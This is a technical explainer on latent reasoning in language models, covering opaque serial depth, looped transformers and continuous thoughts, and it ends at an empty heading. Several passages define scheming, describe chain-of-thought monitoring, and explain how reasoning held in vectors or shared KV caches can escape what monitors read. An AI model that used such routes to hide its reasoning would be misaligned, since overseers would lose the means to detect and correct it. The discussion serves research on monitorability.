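# Latent and continuous reasoning in language models: designs that compute beyond written chain-of-thought

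## Reasoning in text and reasoning in vectors

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal vectors without writing it out as text. Most widely used language models instead solve hard problems by writing intermediate steps in ordinary words and using that text to produce an answer. A growing number of experimental designs move some or all of these steps into the vectors. This may save time and computation, but it leaves less of the reasoning for people to read.

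Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

### One token's path through a transformer

A language model is given a small arithmetic problem: "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?" The model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (The original English–German transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens.) The last token is the question mark, and we will follow it because the model's next token will come from its position.

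The model looks up the question mark in a table that holds one vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding. It had 512 numbers in the model that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent model, Gaperon, whose embeddings have 4,096. A question mark has the same embedding wherever it appears, so Vaswani and colleagues added to it a vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

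The result then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on this position alone. Both add their output to the vector they receive. With a normalisation step left out, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as

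$$m_i = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \ldots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = m_i + \text{FFN}^l(m_i)$$

where $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. A vector of this kind, between one layer and the next, is a hidden state. At the bottom of the stack it represents little more than a question mark. By the top it has to hold whatever the model will use to predict the next token, which in this case means something about apples, a subtraction and an addition.

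Attention is a weighted lookup. From each hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the question mark's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to and including the question mark itself, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

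Here $d_k$ is the length of the keys, and $v_j$ is the value at position $j$. If the token "23" received a weight of 0.6, "20" a weight of 0.3 and all the others together 0.1, the output would consist mostly of the value for "23". Each layer runs several such lookups in parallel with different learned weights, and the original model had eight per layer.

The sum runs only over $j \le i$, so no token can attend to a later one. Adding a token to the end of the text therefore does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the software that runs the model can compute them once and store them in a KV cache. In a 32-layer model, this cache holds 32 sets of keys and values for every token so far.

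After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by another large matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. This completes one forward pass, a single run of the input through the layers. The software then either picks the most probable token or samples one, so that a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. It appends the chosen token to the text, and that token enters the bottom of the stack as the input for the next forward pass.

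Choosing a single token discards most of the information in the final hidden state. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. These figures compare capacity, and a model need not use all the capacity of a vector. Choosing a token also blocks the gradients used in training, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the error. A small change in the probabilities either leaves the chosen token the same or swaps it for a different one, with nothing in between. As Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, no gradient passes from the input of one forward pass back into the output of the previous one.

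The other feature is that information can return to lower layers only through sampled tokens. Later positions also use the keys and values of earlier ones, but those links never lead to a lower layer. A result that the model has worked out by layer 20 is available to layer 21 and above, at the same position or at later ones, but it can reach layer 1 only if the model outputs it as a token and then takes that token as input. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the computation as a grid on which hidden paths go only up or to the right.

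### What written steps add

Chain-of-thought, or CoT, is the text that a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could produce such text if the prompt contained a few worked examples. In one case, the model was given a word problem about apples. When the example in the prompt gave only a question and its answer, the model answered 27, which is wrong. When the example also spelled out its steps, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

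To answer directly, the model must complete both operations in a single pass through its layers, before it predicts the first token of the answer. If it writes "3" first, that token enters at the first layer, where every later forward pass can begin attending to it, and only one addition remains. The model has stored an intermediate result in its own output, which is why Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the chain-of-thought as a form of working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

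Wei and colleagues tested whether the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting comes from the extra forward passes rather than the words. They prompted models to replace the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed at about the level of direct answers, as it did when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer. The prompted models of 2022 therefore benefited from having the content of the steps written before the answer. Only very large models, of around 100 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network), benefited, and they gained most on problems with several steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models, while on single-step problems it brought little or no improvement.

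Developers have since built the habit into training. Reasoning models learn to write long chains-of-thought before they act or answer through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The reward generally depends on the outcome and does not score the reasoning text separately. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning appears in text. Some tasks are too hard for the model to complete without writing, and on others it could manage without writing but tends to write anyway. The 2022 model needed to write out its reasoning to solve the apple problem, but a current model probably would not.

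How much a model can do before it needs to write depends on its opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps it can compute without writing readable text in between.

### Latent reasoning and neuralese

Reasoning in written steps uses computation inefficiently in some respects. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, observe that a standard model spends nearly the same computation on every token in a chain-of-thought, although most tokens are there for fluency and only a few require difficult planning. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, add that each token requires a full forward pass and a calculation over the whole vocabulary.

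A model never works in text alone, of course. Yu and colleagues distinguish an explicit space, made up of the tokens that go in and come out, from a latent space, made up of the hidden states in between, and every forward pass crosses from one to the other and back. What separates the designs is how often they make the return trip. Zhu and colleagues put the contrast in two lines. Written reasoning follows

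$$y_{t+1} = \text{Decode}(\text{Transform}(x_t, S_t))$$

where $x_t$ is the current hidden state, $S_t$ is the stored context, such as the KV cache, and $y_{t+1}$ is a token. Latent reasoning drops the decoding:

$$z_{t+1} = \text{Transform}(z_t, S_t)$$

Now the product of each step, $z_{t+1}$, is itself a vector, and the model goes on from it directly.

Researchers define "latent reasoning" differently. Hao and colleagues note that earlier work mostly used the term for the hidden computation in ordinary transformers. In one line of that work, researchers studied questions that require linking two facts and recovered the unstated intermediate fact from the model's hidden states. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reserves the term "latent reasoning models" for systems that replace written steps with hidden-state computation, including looped transformers. The wider sense is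 more useful for comparing designs because it treats latent reasoning as a matter of degree. An ordinary model does a little of it in every forward pass, and the newer designs allow more.

Neuralese is a narrower and less formal word. It refers to reasoning that a model passes to itself over many steps as a long series of vectors, in place of written notes. Few people would apply it to the hidden states of a single ordinary forward pass.

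### Where the computation repeats

All the designs get their extra reasoning from repetition, as chain-of-thought does. They differ in what they repeat.

A looped transformer sends a token's hidden state through the same layers two or more times before making a prediction. Applying 32 layers twice performs as much computation as a 64-layer stack, with half as many layer weights to store.

Like an ordinary language model, a continuous-thought model passes its output from one position to the next, but it passes a vector instead of a token. In Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, the last hidden state becomes the next input in place of a token's embedding.

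Some models at each step predict a single vector that represents a whole sentence or a group of tokens, and later turn it into words.

A diffusion language model starts with a whole draft of blanks or noise and revises many positions in each round, whereas an ordinary model cannot change earlier tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a recent diffusion counterpart to Google's Gemma 4 models.

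The apple problem roughly illustrates how these designs differ. A looped model might subtract on one pass through its layers and add on the next. A continuous-thought model might carry the 3 forward in a vector without ever printing it. A sentence-level model would produce a vector for something like "three apples were left" before choosing any wording, and a diffusion model could write 27 in an early draft and change it to 9 in a later one. These examples show what each structure permits, but a trained network may divide up the work quite differently.

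Other papers classify these designs differently, and their labels conflict. Zhu and colleagues call recurrence "vertical" when it deepens the computation at one step and "horizontal" when it carries a hidden state along the sequence. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) also uses "vertical" for added depth, but uses "horizontal" for ordinary written chain-of-thought, which lengthens the output. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that add special tokens or vectors to the sequence, such as Coconut, from methods that change what happens inside the model, such as looped transformers.

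Latent designs can also reason in text. A looped transformer can write a chain-of-thought like any other model, but with more computation per token. Sheffield and colleagues discuss the full-bandwidth transformer, which passes a vector to the next position alongside the sampled token, so readable and hidden reasoning run in parallel. A diffusion model's intermediate drafts can consist of ordinary tokens, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think one could reasonably treat such drafts as readable.

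### What the text is for

People use chains-of-thought to look for misbehaviour, such as scheming, as well as to debug models. A model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing aligned with their aims. Chain-of-thought monitoring is one way to look for such misbehaviour. An automated system reads the model's written reasoning, together with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious so that the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely.

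The method assumes there is something to read. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes continuous thoughts as having no inherent textual interpretation. The issue now extends beyond small experimental models, since 2026 reports that OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, uses looping. If models don't need to write out their reasoning, it is unclear what a reader can still learn from the text.

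## How much computation fits between written tokens

A model has to write out its reasoning only when a problem needs more computation than it can do before the next token. How much it can do depends on how much information a token passes on compared with a vector, and on how many steps that each depend on the last can fit between two tokens.

### Bits in a token and in a vector

The gap in raw capacity between a token and a hidden state grows with the width of the model. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most $\log_2 200{,}000$, or about 17.6 bits, while a hidden state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits. A model would have to write about 7,400 tokens, or many pages of text, to convey that many bits.

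Both figures are upper bounds. A token conveys 17.6 bits only if every token in the vocabulary was equally likely. If the model gave the chosen token a probability of 0.9, that token conveys about 0.15 bits.

The raw size of the vector is even more misleading. Small rounding differences rarely change what a model outputs, so the last few bits of each number have little effect. Later layers also process the vector with fixed weight matrices that respond to some patterns in it and ignore others. In an ordinary transformer, the same text always produces the same hidden states, apart from rounding, so a hidden state holds the results of computation the model has already done on the text but, strictly speaking, no information that the text lacks.

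Much of this computation reaches later positions through the keys and values that attention reads. The sampled token is a bottleneck only for results that must pass from the late layers back to the early ones.

Reasoning isn't necessarily readable just because the model outputs few bits at a time. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered defining readable reasoning by the number of bits a model outputs at a time. They noticed that this definition would also include "abstract" chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in newly added tokens. Each of these tokens carries as few bits as an English word but has no assigned meaning that a reader could look up.

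### What the theorems prove

Suppose a model reads a long list of shuffles of five cups and has to work out where each cup ended up. The order of the shuffles matters, so counting them isn't enough. A person would probably keep track of the arrangement after each shuffle, but a transformer that answers immediately has the same number of layers for ten shuffles as for ten thousand.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) report in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels, whatever the input's length, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, the cup problem lies outside this class. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*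 (2026) finds that essentially all known results still tend to place transformers without chain-of-thought inside TC⁰.

Written steps extend this power by an amount that depends on their number. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can solve the cup problem and any other problem that a finite-state machine can solve. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this by constructing a transformer that writes the machine's current state as a token, reads it back together with the next input symbol, and writes the next state. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, they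 can simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

A model can also gain power from extra layers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study transformers that repeat a block of layers more often as the input gets longer. Such a model can combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. For 1,024 shuffles this takes 10 rounds, while writing the arrangement after every shuffle takes 1,024 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a block of eight layers, repeated about $\log_2 n$ times and followed by nine more layers, is enough for an input of $n$ symbols. A similar doubling method lets a model determine whether a route connects two points in a network, although their construction needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space for a network of $n$ points.

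Written steps add much less power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The 2025 paper proves that a transformer with such a short chain-of-thought stays inside TC⁰. A long chain-of-thought, however, can solve problems that logarithmic depth probably can't. One example in P is computing the output of a logic circuit from a description of its gates and inputs. A model whose depth grows only logarithmically can't solve this problem unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

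These are worst-case results, and they leave a good deal open about trained models. The limits apply to a model that must be exactly right on every input of every length, and a fixed model may do well on all the lengths it actually meets. A transformer needs at most $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers for $n$ shuffles if its layers need not be identical, so 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which is what the formula yields without the rounding up.)

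The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. They assume an idealised form of attention, and as Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2023, they don't directly imply that a model can learn to use written steps effectively. For depth, there is some evidence that training can find such weights. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of a task equivalent to the cup problem, restricted to rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. They recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate and kept the best run for each size. On the line they fitted to the results, a model with 6 layers can handle about 23 shuffles and one with 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model adds only about seven shuffles. However, these models trained only on this task and received the correct arrangement after every shuffle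 as a training signal, which a general language model does not.

The proofs also treat tokens as arbitrary symbols, so the written steps need not mean anything to a person. Abstract chain-of-thought would work as well as English.

### Opaque serial depth

The theorems concern how power grows with the length of the input. To compare actual models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed a number that anyone can estimate from a model's design. They treat everything the model computes for a prompt, across all its forward passes, as one large circuit. Each gate performs one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to a single number. They then mark certain points in the circuit as interpretable. In an ordinary language model these are the input tokens and every token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of gates that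 runs between marked points without passing through another:

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\; \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{length}(P)$$

Here $u$ is an interpretable point, $C$ is a circuit that computes $u$ from earlier interpretable points, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. Taking the minimum over circuits keeps the result from depending on how programmers wrote the model. The definition also limits the size of $C$, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace a long computation with a shallow one. Finding the true minimum is usually intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds.

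Operations that run in parallel count as one step. A neuron that multiplies four inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function has a depth of 4. The multiplications take one step, the sum takes two (pairs first, then the two subtotals) and the function takes one. Adding $k$ numbers takes $\log_2 k$ steps, rounded up. Doubling a model's width therefore adds only one step to each such sum, whereas doubling its layers nearly doubles the total depth. For Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on depth of 4,490 for the smallest version, which has 26 layers, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 62.

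Sheffield and colleagues use the same basic definition but count differently. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several small operations often merge into one. This lowers the figure for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 1,954. Numbers from the two methods are therefore not comparable, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's.

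The more important change concerns which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this largely to judgement. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what it outputs at a given point, or asking what training optimised that output for. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that a developer could apply before training begins. Under their rule, outputs count as interpretable if they meet three conditions:

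- The model learned in pre-training to produce human-understandable material, such as text or code, at that point.
- Virtually all the possible outputs take their meaning from that pre-training.
- Developers have not since modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data.

Some designs feed the model a weighted blend of several token embeddings, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues would call interpretable and Sheffield and colleagues would not. Under the newer rule, ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the depth, even if it makes the chain-of-thought impossible to follow. A low depth means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but a reader may still be unable to understand them. Even so, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* uses the measure as a baseline for what companies should disclose.

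### A worked count

Suppose a model has 100 layers and answers a question directly. The longest chain before the first token of its answer is 100 layers.

If the model instead runs 80 of those layers four times and the other 20 once, the chain becomes $20 + 80 \times 4 = 340$ layers.

Now suppose that the original model produces ten continuous thoughts before it answers. It needs ten forward passes to produce the thoughts and one more to turn the last of them into a token, which makes 1,100 layers. (Sheffield and colleagues multiply the number of latent steps by the depth of one pass, which gives 1,000 because it leaves out the final pass.)

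Writing ten ordinary tokens first would also put 1,100 layers in sequence. But a readable token would interrupt the chain after every 100.

To convert layers into operations, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the hidden state and $S$ the length of the text in tokens. With a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes $4 \times 13 + 17 + 17 = 86$ operations.

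| What the model does before its first answer token | Layers in sequence | Longest run of layers without a readable token | The same run in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 100 | 100 | 8,600 |
| Writes ten tokens | 1,100 | 100 | 8,600 |
| Runs 80 of its layers four times | 340 | 340 | 29,240 |
| Produces ten continuous thoughts | 1,100 | 1,100 | 94,600 |

For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with an ordinary chain-of-thought that had a depth above 17,000. They estimate that depth in such models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so a model with sixteen times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. They expect depth to double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing at its historical rate. Running every layer twice would double it immediately. But a looped model isn't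 necessarily deeper than its predecessors. A developer could replace 100 separate layers with 25 that each run four times, which would leave the depth unchanged.

The looped figure also assumes that each loop keeps its own keys and values in the KV cache. MBaert's 2026 LessWrong post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes what can happen when loops share space to save memory. Suppose a model loops ten times but stores only five sets of keys and values. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, so the first loop on the next token can attend to the sixth loop's result from the previous token. A late result then reaches an early loop without passing through a token. Each further token can lengthen this hidden chain, so depth grows with the length of the text.

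Depth is also a crude guide to how much reasoning a model could hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, scores unusually high largely because it repeats a small normalisation procedure in every layer. This accounts for about 12,200 operations, but each run takes in 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their measure. Even where the count is sound, it measures how long a hidden chain of reasoning could be, and a trained model may use only a fraction of that length.

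### What committing to a token does

Sampling a token constrains the model, but it arguably also helps by removing small errors. Suppose a model has worked out that three apples are left, but its hidden state is slightly off, between its usual representations of 3 and 4 and closer to 3. If it writes "3", the next pass begins with the same embedding as it would have without the error. Digital electronics suppress noise in much the same way, by rounding every signal to 0 or 1. If the model feeds the hidden state back instead, the error carries over and the next step may add to it. Writing the token doesn't remove every trace of the error, since later tokens can still attend to the imprecise keys and values, but it does give the early layers of the next pass a clean input.

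The theoretical constructions give this argument some indirect support. In the 2023 proof, the model writes each state as a token and can read it back exactly. The looped transformers of 2025 need what Merrill and Sabharwal call memory management, because values left over from one loop can interfere with the next unless the model resets them. Their method for dividing small integers takes seven layers, the last of which only clears intermediate values. A trained looped model would presumably have to learn a similar step or work despite the leftover values. Written tokens also have the advantage of being familiar from pre-training, whereas Sheffield and colleagues point out that sums of several token embeddings are not.

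Rounding can also introduce errors. If the hidden state had been slightly closer to 4, the model would probably have written "4" and continued from a definite mistake, and the token would not have shown that the choice was close. Random sampling can produce the wrong token even when the hidden state favours the right one. The theorems assume weights that work exactly, so they can't be used to estimate how often writing a token adds an error compared with how often it removes one.

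## Looped transformers: running the same layers several times

Looped transformers date back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, but researchers tried them mostly in small models until 2025, when two teams released Huginn and Ouro, looped language models with over a billion parameters. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts most looped language models into two families named after these two models. The families differ mainly in which layers repeat and whether the original input is fed in again at every loop.

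### How Huginn predicts a token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn as a proof of concept with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers. The first two form a "prelude", the next four a core, and the last two a "coda". Only the core repeats:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

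The prelude $P$ runs once and turns the input tokens $x$ into vectors $e$. The model then fills a second set of vectors of the same size, the state $s_0$, with random noise. In each loop, the core $R$ takes $e$ and the current state and returns a new state. After $r$ loops, the coda $C$ turns the last state into probabilities for the next token. At 32 loops, the calculation is $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers deep.

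Starting from noise is similar to many ordinary calculations that begin with an arbitrary guess. To find the square root of 20, we can guess 3, divide 20 by the guess, and average the result with the guess to get the next one. Repeating this four times gives 4.472, as does starting from 10. Every step uses the number 20, so someone who saw it only at the start and then had just the latest guess could not continue.

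Huginn's core receives $e$ at every loop for the same reason. Geiping and colleagues give the more general example of gradient descent, which finds the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill and has to use the function at each step. If the input entered only at the start, the result would depend on where the process began. Starting from a random state and injecting the input at every loop encourages the core to settle on the same state wherever it began. Each loop first joins the state and $e$ into 10,560 numbers per token, which a learned matrix reduces to the 5,280 that the four layers work on.

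A model that always trained with 32 loops might work only at 32. Geiping and colleagues therefore drew a new loop count at random for each small batch of training text:

$$\tau \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\log \bar{r} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2,\ \sigma\right), \qquad r \sim \text{Poisson}(e^{\tau}) + 1$$

with $\bar{r} = 32$ and, in this formula, $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Most draws fall below the average and a few go far above it.

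Training steps that run many loops would normally need a lot of memory, because calculating gradients requires the intermediate results of every loop. Geiping and colleagues backpropagate through only the last eight loops, so storing these results takes the same amount of memory whether the model ran 10 loops or 100. The earlier loops still improve because they use the same weights as the last eight. The prelude, which processes the input before the first loop, also keeps learning because its output enters each of those eight loops directly.

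### What Huginn gained from more loops

Huginn was trained on about 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics, on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its accuracy rises with the number of loops. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 57.2% with 4 loops, 66.1% with 8 and 69.9% with 32. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions from many subjects, it rose from 23.3%, slightly worse than guessing, to 31.4%. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it solved none with one loop and 42.1% with 32.

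The number of useful loops depends on the task. About eight are enough for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible ending for a passage. On a harder set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, but kept improving up to about 32 when the prompt also contained 25 to 50 solved examples.

The GSM8K result came from prompts that let the model write out its steps, so the loops supplemented a written chain-of-thought. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) suppressed the written steps for comparison and found that the loops could not make up for their absence.

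Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn that passes through the core just once. After 180 billion training tokens, it solved 2.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 10.2% for the looped model. The looped model used far more computation per token, so the comparison shows that looping helps, but not that it uses computation efficiently. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters, and running it 32 times takes roughly as much computation as running a 50-billion-parameter model once. Huginn performed about as well as the first version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and worse than later versions. Geiping and colleagues had the computing budget for only one full training run, and they suggest that an untested data mix and a learning rate they never lowered may have hurt Huginn's performance.

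### Repeating the whole stack

Ouro has no prelude, no coda and no random start. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, take an ordinary transformer and run all of its layers $t$ times:

$$F^{(t)} = \text{lmhead} \circ \underbrace{\mathcal{M}^L \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{M}^L}_{t \text{ times}} \circ \text{emb}$$

The formula reads from right to left. The model looks up the embeddings, sends them through the stack of $L$ layers $t$ times, and converts the result into a score for each token. The input enters only at the beginning. The smaller Ouro model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger one has 2.6 billion in 48. With four loops, the larger model is 192 layers deep. Ouro can also make a prediction after every loop. Training evaluates all of these predictions and weights them using a learned "exit gate" that estimates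 when to stop.

Both models began as one 24-layer model that looped eight times. Its training error kept spiking, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues attribute to gradients that compound from loop to loop. After 3 trillion tokens, they cut the loops to four and copied the layers to make the 48-layer version. Each model was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens in total, almost ten times as many as Huginn.

Ouro's results are much stronger than Huginn's. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the larger Ouro scored 90.9%, compared with 62.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Qwen3 scored higher on MMLU (76.6% to 74.6%) and on the programming test HumanEval (84.8% to 78.7%). Ouro compares less well when both models are trained further and write long chains-of-thought. It solved 64.7% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, on the first attempt, while Qwen3-8B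 solved 73.0%.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency, which is reasonable if "efficiency" means storage. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, more than Qwen3-8B needs. The training data also differed. Ouro's later training stages contained a large share of mathematics, including problems with worked solutions, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead on MATH500 comes from looping.

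Their smaller controlled experiments are more informative about what loops add. Models with and without loops could store about the same amount of factual knowledge (roughly 2 bits per parameter), but the looped ones were much better at tasks that require combining several facts.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model for tasks such as using software tools, sends each token through a single stack of layers twice. According to *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), two passes gave the best trade-off in the developers' tests, with a significant gain in capacity and about 75% of a standard transformer's token efficiency. The developers also compared training a looped model from scratch with converting a finished one.

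### Which layers to repeat

Huginn and Ouro differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from their scores which design is better. Huang and colleagues trained small versions of both on the same 336 billion tokens. Each has 28 distinct layers, with 730 million parameters in total, and reuses some or all of them to reach a depth of 112 layers. The Ouro version runs all 28 layers four times. The Huginn version runs the first 8 layers once, the middle 12 eight times, and the last 8 once. For comparison, they also trained two models without loops, one with 28 layers and one with 112.

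| Score (%) | 28 layers, no loops | All 28 layers, four times | Middle 12 layers, eight times | The same, with input injected at each loop | 112 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 38.8 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 29.2 | 47.6 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 21.3 | 29.9 | 28.7 | 34.2 | 42.1 |

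Repeating the middle layers clearly helped with mathematics. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the outer layers can then specialise in processing the input and producing the output, while the middle layers handle the steps in between. Injecting the input improved programming and other tasks that depend on details in the prompt, but slightly lowered mathematics scores. The random start brought no consistent benefit. Even so, the complete Huginn design beat the Ouro design on all ten of the team's benchmarks.

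The last column shows how far repetition can replace separate layers. Looping the middle layers closed 94% of the gap between the 28-layer and 112-layer models on GSM8K, but only a quarter of it on TriviaQA. This difference agrees with the Ouro experiments on stored knowledge, since repeating layers adds no weights to store facts.

The advantage of the Huginn design also held in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Among these models, a looped model outperformed a 112-layer model on GSM8K and matched it on MATH500, using the same amount of computation and a quarter of the stored parameters.

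### Adding loops to a finished model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of computation, and developers already have many ordinary models they could convert instead. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted TinyLlama, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.2, each with about a billion parameters, into looped models.

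McLeish and colleagues turned the first 4 of TinyLlama's 22 layers into a prelude, layers 11 to 18 into a core and the last 4 into a coda, and removed the other six. The core can be looped because all the layers add to the same running vector, so the output of layer 18 has roughly the form of layer 11's usual input. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) treats the remaining mismatch as one of two central difficulties, along with preserving what the original model could do.

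The converted model therefore needs further training. McLeish and colleagues first trained it on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text to recover from the conversion, then on another 26 billion that included mathematics and general instruction data. Separate experiments showed that starting with few loops and gradually increasing the average number during training saved computation without making the final model worse.

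With an average of 4 loops in training and 32 in testing, the converted TinyLlama solved 51.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 45.2% for the original model after the same further training. With just one loop, the converted model solved 26.5%, so it depended heavily on the repetition. On most tests outside mathematics, it did about as well as the original or slightly better, despite having fewer parameters. In tests on mathematical data, McLeish and colleagues also found that looped models did better than non-looped models that had used the same amount of training computation.

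Reusing the old weights saves a lot of training. McLeish and colleagues compared a model converted from Llama-3.2 with one of the same shape that started from random weights. They estimate from the trend in training error that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. These models are all small, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

### What each loop costs

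A looped model needs less memory for its weights, but it uses more of nearly every other resource as the number of loops rises. The loops run one after another, so the time spent in the repeated layers grows in proportion to their number. The benefit grows more slowly. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that accuracy rose with the logarithm of total depth in experiments with a 4-layer model run up to 12 times. At that rate, going from 4 loops to 8 would add about as many points as going from 2 to 4, but would take twice as much additional computation.

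Looping also increases the memory needed for the text. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software stores separate keys and values for every loop, so a block of layers that runs four times takes up four times the space in the KV cache. For a 1,000-token text, the extra space would be enough for 3,000 more tokens in an unlooped model with the same layers. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubled the model's peak memory use for attention. On a computer with 32 GiB of shared memory, this left too little room for long tasks until he changed the software to process the prompt in chunks.

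Loops can share cache space. When Geiping and colleagues limited Huginn to four sets of keys and values, with later loops overwriting those from earlier ones, its score on a conversation benchmark did not fall (5.86, against 5.63 without sharing). But this kind of sharing can let hidden computation continue from one token to the next.

### Why hidden states drift or collapse

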